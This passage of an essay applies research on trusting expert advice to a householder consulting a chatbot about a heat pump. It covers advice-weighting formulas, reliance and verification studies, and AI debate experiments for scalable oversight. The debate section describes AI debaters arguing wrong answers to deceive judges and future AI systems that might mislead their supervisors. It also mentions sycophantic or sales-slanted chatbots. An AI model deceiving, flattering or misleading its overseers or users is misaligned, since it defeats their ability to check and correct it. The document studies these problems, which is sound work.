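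A dashboard of this kind could show the householder that the chatbot had assumed he was an engineer. It wouldn't show that the chatbot had assumed his house was well insulated unless somebody had trained a probe for that. A simpler remedy is to include the assumptions in the answer. If the householder reads that the figures are for a house with an insulated loft and radiators large enough to heat it with cooler water, he can look in the loft and ask someone to check the radiators.

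## Weighing advice, checking sources and asking questions

A householder who isn't sure of a chatbot's answer can give it less weight, check it elsewhere, or ask the chatbot more questions. He can do all of this alone, without learning how heating systems work. But he needs a way to decide how far to trust a source on a subject he doesn't know, which is an old problem in philosophy.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

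In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and can't judge the subject. The novice may still have evidence about the experts: their arguments, whether other experts agree, their credentials, their interests, and their track records. The householder usually has one chatbot rather than two rival experts, but the same evidence is relevant to how far to trust it.

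Most of an expert's arguments rest on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which only someone with the expertise can assess. So a novice has to judge how the experts argue. If one expert rebuts every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are an unreliable sign of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. A chatbot can reply smoothly to any objection within seconds, so the householder learns very little from how it argues. He would do better to look for exoteric statements, which a novice can assess. If the chatbot says that his radiators can heat the house with water at 50°C, he can set his present boiler to 50°C during a cold week and see whether the rooms stay warm.

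Agreement between sources helps only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose the odds are even that a heat pump suits a house, and that a chatbot says yes 80% of the time when the pump is suitable and 20% of the time when it isn't. A yes raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. If an equally accurate installer judges the house independently and also says yes, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if a friend just repeats the chatbot's answer, the odds stay at 4 to 1, because the friend would have agreed whether or not the chatbot was right.

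A friend who repeats a chatbot's answer adds no evidence that it is true, even if he repeats the chatbot only 80% of the time, provided he is as likely to repeat it when it is wrong as when it is right. Goldman proves this in general and calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The web page a chatbot took its answer from is much the same, since it will match the answer whether or not the answer is true.

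Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because they show that other experts were satisfied with someone's training. A chatbot's nearest equivalent is its benchmark scores, but these predict its performance on easier questions less well than exam results predict a person's.

On interests, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. When a nonprofit organisation had paid for the research, 38% of the reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% when a drug company had paid. He notes that a novice can often learn an expert's interests fairly easily. The householder can find out who runs a chatbot and whether it carries advertisements, but he normally can't read its instructions.

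Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because a statement that only experts can assess today may become obvious to everyone later. Few people in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right, or keeps repairing broken air conditioners, must know something that other people don't. The householder can build up such a record for a chatbot on questions whose answers he can soon check, such as why his boiler shows a fault code, but not on whether he chose the right heating system.

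### How much weight to give the advice

Suppose the householder and the chatbot each estimate his monthly heating bill after the switch. Their errors are independent and average out to zero, with a typical size (standard deviation) of σu for the user and σa for the adviser. If he gives the chatbot's figure a weight of w and his own a weight of 1 − w, the average squared error of the combined estimate is

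(1 − w)²σu² + w²σa²

This is smallest where its slope is zero, that is, where wσa² = (1 − w)σu², which gives

w = σu² ÷ (σu² + σa²)

If his typical error is £20 and the chatbot's is £5, the best weight for the chatbot's estimate is 400 ÷ 425, or 0.94. His combined estimate then has a typical error of £4.85, only slightly less than the £5 from using the chatbot's figure alone. If he gives the chatbot's estimate a weight of only 0.35, his typical error is £13.12. The table shows the results for other advisers.

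| Adviser's typical error | Best weight on the advice | Typical error at the best weight | Typical error at a weight of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £40 | 0.20 | £17.89 | £19.10 |
| £20 | 0.50 | £14.14 | £14.76 |
| £10 | 0.80 | £8.94 | £13.46 |
| £5 | 0.94 | £4.85 | £13.12 |

Giving the advice a weight of 0.35 costs him about 60p when the adviser is as good as he is, and more than £8 when the adviser is much better. So someone who gives every adviser about a third of the weight loses the most money with the best advisers.

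The formula assumes that the errors are independent. If the householder got his ideas from the same websites the chatbot was trained on, their errors will tend to go the same way, and his own estimate adds even less. If his error is £20, the chatbot's is £5 and the correlation is 0.25, the best weight on the chatbot's estimate is exactly 1. If he knows something the chatbot doesn't, such as how cold the back bedroom gets, he should tell the chatbot and ask for a new estimate rather than average the two.

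Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, measured how much weight people give to advice. Their 89 participants watched moving dots for half a second, estimated which direction some of them were going, and rated their own confidence. They then saw an artificial adviser's estimate and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the true direction. Each participant worked with seven advisers in turn. The advisers were on average about as accurate as the participants, so the best average weight for their advice was about 0.5, but participants in the first of the two experiments gave it 0.36.

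The advice still helped, raising the share of accurate answers in that experiment from 42% to 51%. With an adviser designed to be 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, the share rose by 16 points. But participants would have gained another 6 points by just copying that adviser, or another 12 by making the best use of the information they had. When the adviser was less accurate than they were, participants did about as well as they could have.

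Participants rated the more accurate adviser about 10 points above themselves, so they weren't simply failing to notice which adviser was better. Before each round of the second experiment, the researchers told participants how accurate they and the adviser were, and the average weight participants gave the advice was 0.35. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) compares this to admitting that an adviser usually knows more but deciding too often that this case is different.

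Participants in the top third at weighing advice gained 13 points on average, while those in the bottom third gained almost nothing from most advisers. People whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy tended to weigh advice better. That makes sense, because the right weight depends on the size of a person's own errors as well as the adviser's.

### Too much reliance and too little

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, also found that people underused a good adviser. They asked 373 people to judge whether written statements about events such as operations and car accidents were true. Each statement came with a verdict, on a scale from certain lie to certain truth, that participants took to be from an AI lie detector. One version was right 89% of the time and the other 54%. The better version's verdicts had an AUC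 of 0.90, but the judgments of people who saw them had an AUC of only 0.76. With the worse version, people did no better than the verdicts.

People's judgments differed from the AI's mostly when it called a statement a lie, and the gap was wider when the AI was more confident. Some of this pattern could occur even if nobody objected to confident accusations. Suppose 0 means a certain lie and 100 a certain truth, and a reader who leans towards belief, at 60, gives every verdict the same weight by moving halfway towards it. A verdict of 40 takes her to 50, which is 10 points from the AI. A verdict of 4 takes her to 32, which is 28 points from it. The researchers assigned the confidence levels at random, so a confident verdict was no more likely to be right than a hesitant one. The AI was 89% accurate, and the readers' mistake was to adjust its verdicts at all, whatever its confidence.

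These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which people followed most of a chatbot's wrong advice, perhaps because people stick to an answer they already hold. Zonca's participants had committed to an answer before they saw any advice, while Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chat before thinking about the problem.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered a question, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw the AI's answer. When the two answers differed, each extra point of confidence cut the odds that they would adopt the AI's answer by 42%. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when people read them first, and much less once they had formed an opinion from the reviews.

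But people who already have an answer are often still swayed by an AI. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), between 38% and 44% of participants switched from approval to rejection after talking to an AI. Jones's students often gave up correct answers they had been sure of. Loconte's participants, however, underused the AI's verdict even though they saw it before they answered. They may have had something like a prior answer, since people tend to assume that others are telling the truth. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reviews similarly mixed findings. People often discount advice that is far from their first judgment, yet clinicians have moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it at first.

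I think a better explanation is that people adjust too little for the quality of the adviser. Zonca's participants gave more weight to more accurate advisers, but adjusted only about a third as much as they should have. Someone who gives all advisers similar weight will rely too little on good ones and too much on bad ones. Researchers who plant many wrong answers will then find overreliance, and researchers who provide an excellent adviser will find underreliance.

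*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) found both mistakes in one experiment. In each round, participants could make a judgment themselves, such as whether a hotel review was fake, or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. The researchers varied how many of the systems were "lemons", an economist's term for products with hidden defects. Some participants saw no information about the systems, and some saw each system's accuracy score. Another group, which faced the largest share of lemons, saw both the accuracy score and a data quality score, which indicated how well the system would handle new cases.

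Participants who saw no scores delegated too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only slightly from experience. Seeing the accuracy score helped participants avoid bad systems, enough to make up for there being twice as many, though it helped less when most systems were bad. It didn't change how often they delegated. Participants who saw both scores avoided the bad systems, but they delegated only about 58% of their judgments to systems that were right 90% of the time. They earned roughly 20% less than they would have by delegating everything.

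This fits Zonca's second experiment, in which people who knew exactly how good an adviser was still gave its advice too little weight. Information about quality seems to help people choose an adviser much more than it helps them decide how far to follow the advice. A published accuracy score might therefore help the householder choose a better chatbot without improving how he uses its answers.

Presenting the advice differently may not solve the problem either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice that was right 75% of the time. The presentation affected how often they followed the advice, but not how well they told correct advice from flawed advice.

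### A slant in an unknown direction

If the householder knows that the chatbot's estimates of his heating bill are biased upwards by £15, perhaps because the chatbot belongs to a company that sells boilers, he can subtract £15 and use the formula as before.

If the chatbot's estimates are equally likely to be £15 too high or £15 too low, subtracting £15 removes the slant when they are too high but doubles it to £30 when they are too low. He can instead treat the slant as extra error and give the chatbot less weight. The chatbot's average squared error is then 25 + 225 = 250, so the best weight falls from 0.94 to 400 ÷ 650, or 0.62. His typical error is £12.40, compared with £4.85 if there were no slant. The slant still moves his estimate up or down by about £9, and his own error now affects the estimate more. Lowering the weight can only reduce the slant's effect, because he would need to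 know its direction to cancel it.

Sycophancy is easier to deal with, because the householder can change what he seems to want. If he asks once as an enthusiast and once as a sceptic, and the two attitudes shift the estimate by £15 in opposite directions, averaging the answers removes the slant. This wouldn't work with a chatbot designed to sell him something, because both answers would be slanted the same way.

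### Looking it up

In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six factual questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. They could open any web page, and a browser extension recorded which ones they visited. Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages for every question, and 63 never opened any. People were more likely to check if they trusted chatbots less or thought the question was hard for the chatbot. Whether the chatbot's answer was wrong had no detectable effect on whether people checked it.

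Opening more ordinary web pages didn't predict more accurate answers, though consulting other AI tools did. This may be because the researchers looked for questions on which online sources conflict, and for the chatbot's wrong answer they chose the most common misleading answer in the search results. Anyone who looked it up was likely to find the same mistake. Ordinary facts about heat pumps are probably easier to confirm. Only about 1% of the ordinary pages people opened came from links the chatbot supplied, so most people went to search results rather than reading its sources.

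In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses* (Huang and Hong, 2025), fifteen young adults judged 30 of ChatGPT's answers about Alzheimer's disease, 28 of them right and 2 wrong, first without search results. They then judged them again with ten Google results beside each answer.

| | Without search results | With search results |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70% | 77% |
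| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 74% |
| Time per question | 39 seconds | 82 seconds |

Their overall score improved because nearly all the answers were right, but they became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection, and most first-round rejections of wrong answers were of this kind. So the search results seem to have led participants to accept wrong answers they had been unsure about. One of the wrong answers was that tremor is common in Alzheimer's disease. The search results linked tremor to Parkinson's disease but didn't explain the difference. Participants who opened more links accepted fewer wrong answers, though two wrong answers and 15 people are too few to support firm conclusions.

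People check a chatbot's answers more often when a tool for doing so is right in front of them. Liao and Sundar had 477 people put a question to a health chatbot that gave false answers, including that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to check the answer, some could choose whether to click it, and some had no such option. According to McVerry, nearly half of the people who had the choice checked. Trust in the chatbot fell only among people who clicked a button, and not among those who just saw the warning icon. Since every answer was false, the experiment didn't test whether the button would also reassure people about true answers.

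Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, tried to get people to open a chatbot's sources by changing the chatbot's manner. They cite earlier research in which few people clicked on the links, but those who did made more accurate decisions. Their 57 participants searched for health information with one of two versions of a chatbot that differed in warmth and formality. The results suggest that a chatbot's manner can influence how often people use the source pages, and that the effect depends on how well they understand health information.

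People who look at a chatbot's sources don't always check the claim itself. Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026), in *When the source is a bot*, watched 30 adults research scientific questions with Bing Chat in 2023. To confirm an answer, participants often checked whether the chatbot had summarised its sources accurately, rather than whether independent sources agreed. They also judged sources by whether they recognised the name instead of evaluating the source itself. Checking a summary against its source can expose a claim the chatbot invented, but it won't reveal that the source is wrong.

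Whether people check what an AI says seems to depend largely on their general attitude to AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who felt less inclined to rely on an AI used the underlying evidence more (a correlation of −0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

It would be more sensible for people to decide whether to check an answer by how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and a check takes an extra 43 seconds, as it did for Huang and Hong's participants. Someone who checks every answer then spends about 14 minutes for each wrong answer they look up, and longer for each one they catch, because some checks miss the error. That is far too long for a question about the colour of a turtle in a film, but very little for a question about radiators that could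 cost £2,000.

### Questioning the chatbot

A conversation also lets the householder ask the chatbot to defend its answer. All 30 of Dabran-Zivan's participants talked with Bing Chat, but none used the conversation to test the chatbot's credibility. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who sent the chatbot more messages got more questions right when right and wrong first answers were counted together. The researchers didn't assign people to send more messages, so the extra messages may not have caused the difference. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites research in which conversation helped people rely on AI more appropriately than fixed explanations did, and other research in which conversation led people to rely on wrong advice.

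Goldman's argument about agreement helps explain which questions are worth asking. A reply is evidence about the first answer only if the chatbot would have replied differently had that answer been wrong. Suppose the chatbot's answer has an 80% chance of being right, and the householder asks whether it is sure. If the chatbot says yes 90% of the time when it is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong, a yes raises the chance only to 82%.

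He could ask "What would change this answer?" instead. The reply can be useful even if the chatbot hasn't detected a problem. If it says that small radiators would change the answer, he learns that the earlier answer left out something he hadn't thought to ask about. He can then ask what he would see in his house if the radiators were too small. That could lead him to the test with the boiler set to 50°C, whose result doesn't depend on the chatbot. The chatbot might still leave out the radiators, or he might miss them in a long list of conditions.

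### AI literacy

The evidence is mixed on whether people who know more about AI use it more carefully. In *Personalized to Persuade*, people with higher AI literacy relied on the AI more. In *The Decision to Verify*, people with higher chatbot literacy did better when the chatbot was wrong and no worse when it was right, which is what good training should achieve. They weren't significantly more likely to open web pages, so they may have been better at judging the answers themselves.

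Neither result shows what training would do, because the researchers measured literacy rather than teaching it. On the scale in *The Decision to Verify*, people rated how familiar they were with seven items related to AI and chatbots, and frequent users scored higher (a correlation of 0.41). A course could raise that score by explaining what a language model is, but the householder would still not know which of the chatbot's statements about heating to doubt. Telling people specifically where a chatbot tends to fail, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, looks more promising.

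## Setting a second AI against the first

A householder who asks a chatbot what would change its advice to buy a heat pump still depends on it to mention his radiators. A company that sells gas boilers would bring them up unprompted, because small radiators are a reason not to buy a heat pump. Someone who wants the opposite decision can find an omission that the listener couldn't find himself. Economists have worked out when relying on an opponent in this way succeeds, and researchers have tested it by having two people or two AIs argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do.

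### Two sellers with opposite aims

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. As in the disclosure games with one seller, the listener can verify what the speakers tell him. A listener who faces one seller has to know what the seller might be hiding and assume the worst about it. He may not need to do either if he faces speakers whose interests are sufficiently opposed.

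Suppose a heat pump seller and a boiler seller both know the house, and the householder believes what they show him without wondering what they have left out. If he is about to order the pump but his radiators are too small for it, the boiler seller gains by showing him the measurements. If he is about to reject a pump that would suit him, the pump seller gains by showing him the facts he lacks. Whenever he is heading for the wrong decision, one of the sellers wants to change his mind and has the evidence to do it, so he ends up making the right decision even though he had never thought about radiators.

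The argument needs several conditions:

- Both speakers know the relevant facts.
- They can prove those facts to the listener.
- Whenever the listener is about to choose wrongly, at least one speaker prefers the right choice.
- The listener would choose correctly if he had all the facts in front of him.

The speakers don't have to disagree about everything. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) analyses a listener with two options and speakers who each lean towards one of them. Suppose the pump seller wants a sale unless the householder would lose more than £1,000, and the boiler seller wants to prevent the sale unless the householder would gain more than £1,000. With only the pump seller, the householder may buy a pump that leaves him £500 worse off. With both, the boiler seller proves that the householder would lose money, and the householder keeps his boiler. If the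 householder would gain £500, the pump seller proves that instead.

Competition generally isn't enough to protect a naive listener if the speakers' interests are too similar. Two installers who both sell heat pumps have the same reason to keep quiet about radiators. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008) similarly distinguish between having several media firms and hearing several points of view in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*. A householder who can choose among many chatbot companies won't necessarily find advisers who disagree.

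Speakers with opposed interests can still leave him uninformed. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) cites settings in which competition reduces disclosure, and *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* notes that most earlier models assume the speakers have identical information. That assumption doesn't hold if, for example, one boiler seller has never seen the radiators and so can't show that they are too small.

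### Debates about a hidden story

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a similar contest for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In a debate, two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that an AI trained to win debates would learn to tell the truth.

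To test this, researchers created a knowledge gap. They took hard questions about science-fiction stories, gave each question one right and one wrong answer, and let only the debaters read the story. The judges couldn't rely on general knowledge because the stories were invented.

In the first experiments, arguments for competing answers did not help people choose the right one. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. Some also saw short extracts that human writers had chosen to support each answer, and some saw both the extracts and the writers' arguments. Workers did best with the extracts but no arguments. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments and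 gave 16 selected judges five minutes for each judgment. The judges answered 72.2% of questions correctly with the arguments and 74.8% without them, which was not a reliable difference.

These judges could search the story themselves, so they needed the debaters less. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let judges see only the arguments and the short passages the debaters chose to quote. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so debaters could not pass off invented ones. For comparison, the judges also questioned single advisers, each of whom argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Most debaters and advisers were students with debating experience.

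Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the debates and 74% of the single-adviser sessions. The debates were also shorter and revealed less of the story, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8%.

The judges' mistakes fit the theory. In 52% of the mistakes with a single adviser, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. In a debate, an opponent can quote that evidence, but only if he notices it. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater failed to make good use of important evidence. In 25%, which overlaps with the 46%, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other.

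Debate had no such advantage over a single adviser when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its single-adviser sessions. GPT-4 provided few new quotations and was bad at deceiving judges. In the single-adviser sessions, judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results with AI debaters. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. Human judges got 88% right after a debate, 78% after questioning a single adviser and 60% with only the question. AI judges got 76%, 54% and 48% in the same three conditions.

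More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, but a more persuasive adviser working alone made them less accurate. Extra persuasive skill helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one. Letting people question the debaters didn't help, perhaps because each debater already had a reason to point out the weaknesses in the other's case.

Verified quotations were very important to the AI judge's accuracy, which fell under both arrangements when Khan and colleagues removed them. The judge did best with quotations and no arguments, much like Parrish's workers. Without verified quotations, a dishonest debater can invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right.

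### Questions with no story to quote

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine sets of questions, with AI models as the judges. Debate beat the single adviser on all nine. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, every judge except the weakest also did better with a debate than alone. But all of them did better still when they read the article themselves.

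Other sets, which included mathematics, logic and science, had no hidden article. On these, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 gained from it, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference, and the weakest and strongest judges did worse. (The strongest was the same model as the debaters, so it had little to learn from them.)

A quotation can supply what a judge is missing when that is a piece of text. But if two debaters disagree about a step in a proof, they can both point to it, and a judge who can't do the mathematics still won't know who is right. Similarly, the boiler seller can show that a radiator is 60 centimetres wide, because the householder can measure it. He will find it harder to show that this is too small for a heat pump, because the pump seller can produce a calculation too. Such cases don't meet Milgrom and Roberts's condition that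 the listener would choose correctly once he had all the facts.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical. Participants judged whether specific claims were true before and after a session with GPT-4o, which had reference sources to cite. When two AIs debated a claim, participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. When a single AI adviser argued a randomly assigned side, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

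Debate had a clear advantage among people with mainstream views. A single adviser talked them out of a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for a debate. Sceptics were also more accurate after a debate than after a single adviser (69.0% versus 64.3%), but that difference could be due to chance.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a specific claim, with no hidden text to quote. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser ended at about 50%.

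The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above guessing. The debate group also started about 10 points below the single-adviser group and finished about 9 points above it. Judging from the percentages, the groups had only 92 and 80 people, so that final gap could easily be due to chance.

The table shows the results for human judges.

| Study and debaters | What the debaters could show | Before or without help | Single adviser | Debate |
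|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | verified quotations | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | verified quotations | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | verified quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o | cited sources | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | arguments only | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

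Judges were most accurate where they could rely on quotations and least accurate where they had only arguments, even though those arguments came from the most capable model. The questions and the judges' beliefs also differed, so the table can't show how much of the gap in accuracy was due to quotations. Khan's experiment without quotations is better evidence that quotations matter, although its judge was an AI.

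### When one good adviser is better

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is much like a judge with a single adviser. But the advisers in these experiments argued for the wrong answer half the time, and a good chatbot is wrong much less often.

Rahman's results show how much this matters. Combining their figures, people were right 84% of the time when the single adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If they had responded in the same way to an adviser that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would have been

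0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 37% = 79%

That is better than the 70% they achieved with a debate. People do better with the single adviser than with a debate once the adviser is right more than about 70% of the time. In Michael's experiment with human experts, the same calculation puts the threshold at about 86%. Someone who accepted every answer from the adviser that was right 90% of the time would do better than either group.

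In Carro's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that served as one of the AI judges, got about 85% of the questions right before it saw any debate. A participant who only wanted the right answer would have done far better to ask Sonnet 4 than to judge a debate between two copies of a stronger model.

When an adviser can choose its own answer, a debate mainly helps the judge catch the adviser's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues compared such an adviser working alone with a debate in which a second AI always argued against the adviser's answer. In the debate, AI judges rejected many more wrong answers but also somewhat more right ones. On questions about an article the judges couldn't see, the adviser chose correctly 88% of the time, and the judges were more accurate overall with the adviser alone.

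People can also benefit a lot from one imperfect adviser. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it.

The case for an opponent is much stronger when the adviser has an aim of its own. If an installer's chatbot recommends a heat pump to everyone, and pumps suit half the houses, its advice is right only half the time. These experiments recreated that situation, and people who can't see a chatbot's instructions may not know they are in it. Debate's designers were also thinking of future AI systems that might mislead their supervisors, but debate may become less effective as those systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which debate did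 best among the methods tested, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Asking a second chatbot

The householder is more likely to put his question to a second chatbot than to stage a debate. Suppose he asks two chatbots whether a heat pump would suit his house, yes or no, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If each has an error rate of e and the correlation between their errors is r, both are wrong with probability

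e² + r × e(1 − e)

If two AIs each get a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. When both are wrong they give the same answer, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | They disagree | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | Share of the first chatbot's errors exposed |
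|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 1.2% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 13.5% | 3.8% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 6.0% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 7.8% | 4.5% | 8.1% | 23% |

If the two chatbots' errors have a correlation of 0.5, agreement between them reduces the chance that the answer is wrong only from 10% to 6%. When two equally accurate chatbots disagree, each is right half of the time, so the user learns that the answer needs checking but not which chatbot to believe.

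That can still be useful. At a correlation of 0.5, the chatbots disagree on 9 questions in 100, and the first chatbot is wrong on 4 or 5 of them. The suspicious user in the earlier example had to check 13 answers to catch 4 errors. At the same £200 per check and £2,000 per mistake, checking the 9 disagreements would cost £1,800 and save about £9,000.

Available measurements suggest that models' errors are far from independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. If the errors had been independent, 15 models that were each right 75% of the time would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time.

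The 87% measures how often models make the same mistake when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often they are wrong together, so it is not the correlation in the table. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for both by taking all pairs of answers in which at least one is wrong and finding the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. For the two heat pump chatbots, this share would be about 5% if their errors were independent and 38% at a correlation of 0.5.

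Chatbots from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in one collection, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. No link between the two models had been publicly disclosed. Their answers also agreed almost perfectly overall, so asking the second model would have added almost nothing. This pair was extreme, but more accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors. A householder who picks the two best chatbots may therefore get a less independent second opinion than they expect.

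*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. All four models were wrong on six of the questions, and GPT-4.1 and the Claude models tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample was too small to show that they chose the same wrong option more often than chance, but it shows that two chatbots can confidently give the same wrong answer.

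Omissions are easier for a second chatbot to fix, because only one of the two has to mention the missing point. If each chatbot leaves out the radiators 40% of the time, both will leave them out 16% of the time when their omissions are independent, and 28% of the time when the correlation between them is 0.5. The householder also doesn't have to decide which chatbot is right, because once either mentions the radiators, he can ask someone to check them.

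It is probably best to ask the second chatbot for its own answer before showing it the first one's. In Carro's experiments, panels of seven AI judges discussed their verdicts. When the judges were copies of one model, those in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6%. On panels of different models, they abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%. A second chatbot that has seen the first one's answer may likewise go along with it, particularly if both run on the same model.

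Once he has both answers, the householder can ask the second chatbot to play the boiler seller and make the best case against the heat pump. It will find objections whether or not the pump suits his house, so its objecting is no evidence against the pump. But if it says that his radiators are too small for cooler water, he can test that by turning down the water temperature on his present boiler.

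## Trust and learning over repeated use

A householder who has used a chatbot for a year has much more evidence about it than someone who opened it yesterday. He could learn from experience how far to trust it. He could also learn enough about heating to depend less on the chatbot.

### What a track record requires

A user can learn from an outcome only if he sees it, sees it soon enough to act on it, and can trace it to the answer. Computer code often meets these conditions. If a chatbot writes a program that calls a function that doesn't exist, the program crashes within seconds and the error message gives the line. (A program that runs smoothly and adds up the wrong column gives no such warning.)

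Advice about health or money often meets none of these conditions. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary and career advice arrive late, that a failed job application may have nothing to do with the advice, and that some questions about history or relationships never get a decisive answer.

Heating advice is nearly as hard to judge from experience. Suppose a chatbot recommends a poor setting that adds £100 a year to a householder's bills, which already vary by about £200 from one winter to the next because of weather and prices. Averaging over n winters reduces that variation to £200/√n. He would need 16 winters to get it down to £50, when an extra £100 would stand out reasonably well. He would also need to know what his bills would have been with the right setting.

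### With and without feedback

Jones and colleagues tested the effect of feedback in experiments with GPT-4.5. Each student had five conversations with the same assistant. In the first four, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the assistant always argued against the student's own answer. The table shows how often it succeeded.

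| Experiment | Feedback | Persuaded after four right answers | Persuaded after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second | no | 90% | 89% |
| Third | yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third | no | 38% | 48% |

In the first two experiments, the student felt unsure about the fifth question. In the third experiment, the student was nearly certain about it and right, so the assistant was always wrong.

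Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not detectably reduce how readily students followed the assistant on a later question they knew little about. The students had noticed some signs of trouble, though. In the second experiment, the assistant that was always wrong won only 53% of its disagreements in the first four conversations, compared with 83% for the one that was always right. Afterwards, students also rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often.

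Feedback correctly taught students that an assistant with a good record was reliable, but this also made them more likely to follow it when it was wrong. In the third experiment, the assistant that had been right four times persuaded 67% of students to give up a correct answer, compared with 38% when students had received no feedback.

The 61% in the first row may partly reflect sensible reasoning rather than a failure to learn. Suppose a student starts out expecting the assistant to be right 90% of the time, and gives that expectation as much weight as ten observed answers. After four wrong answers, he should expect it to be right 9 ÷ 14, or 64%, of the time. On a question where he can only guess, he should still follow it. He should lower his estimate much further if he thinks someone may have set the assistant up to mislead him. Students who had seen it fail four times rated honest error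 and deliberate deception as about equally likely.

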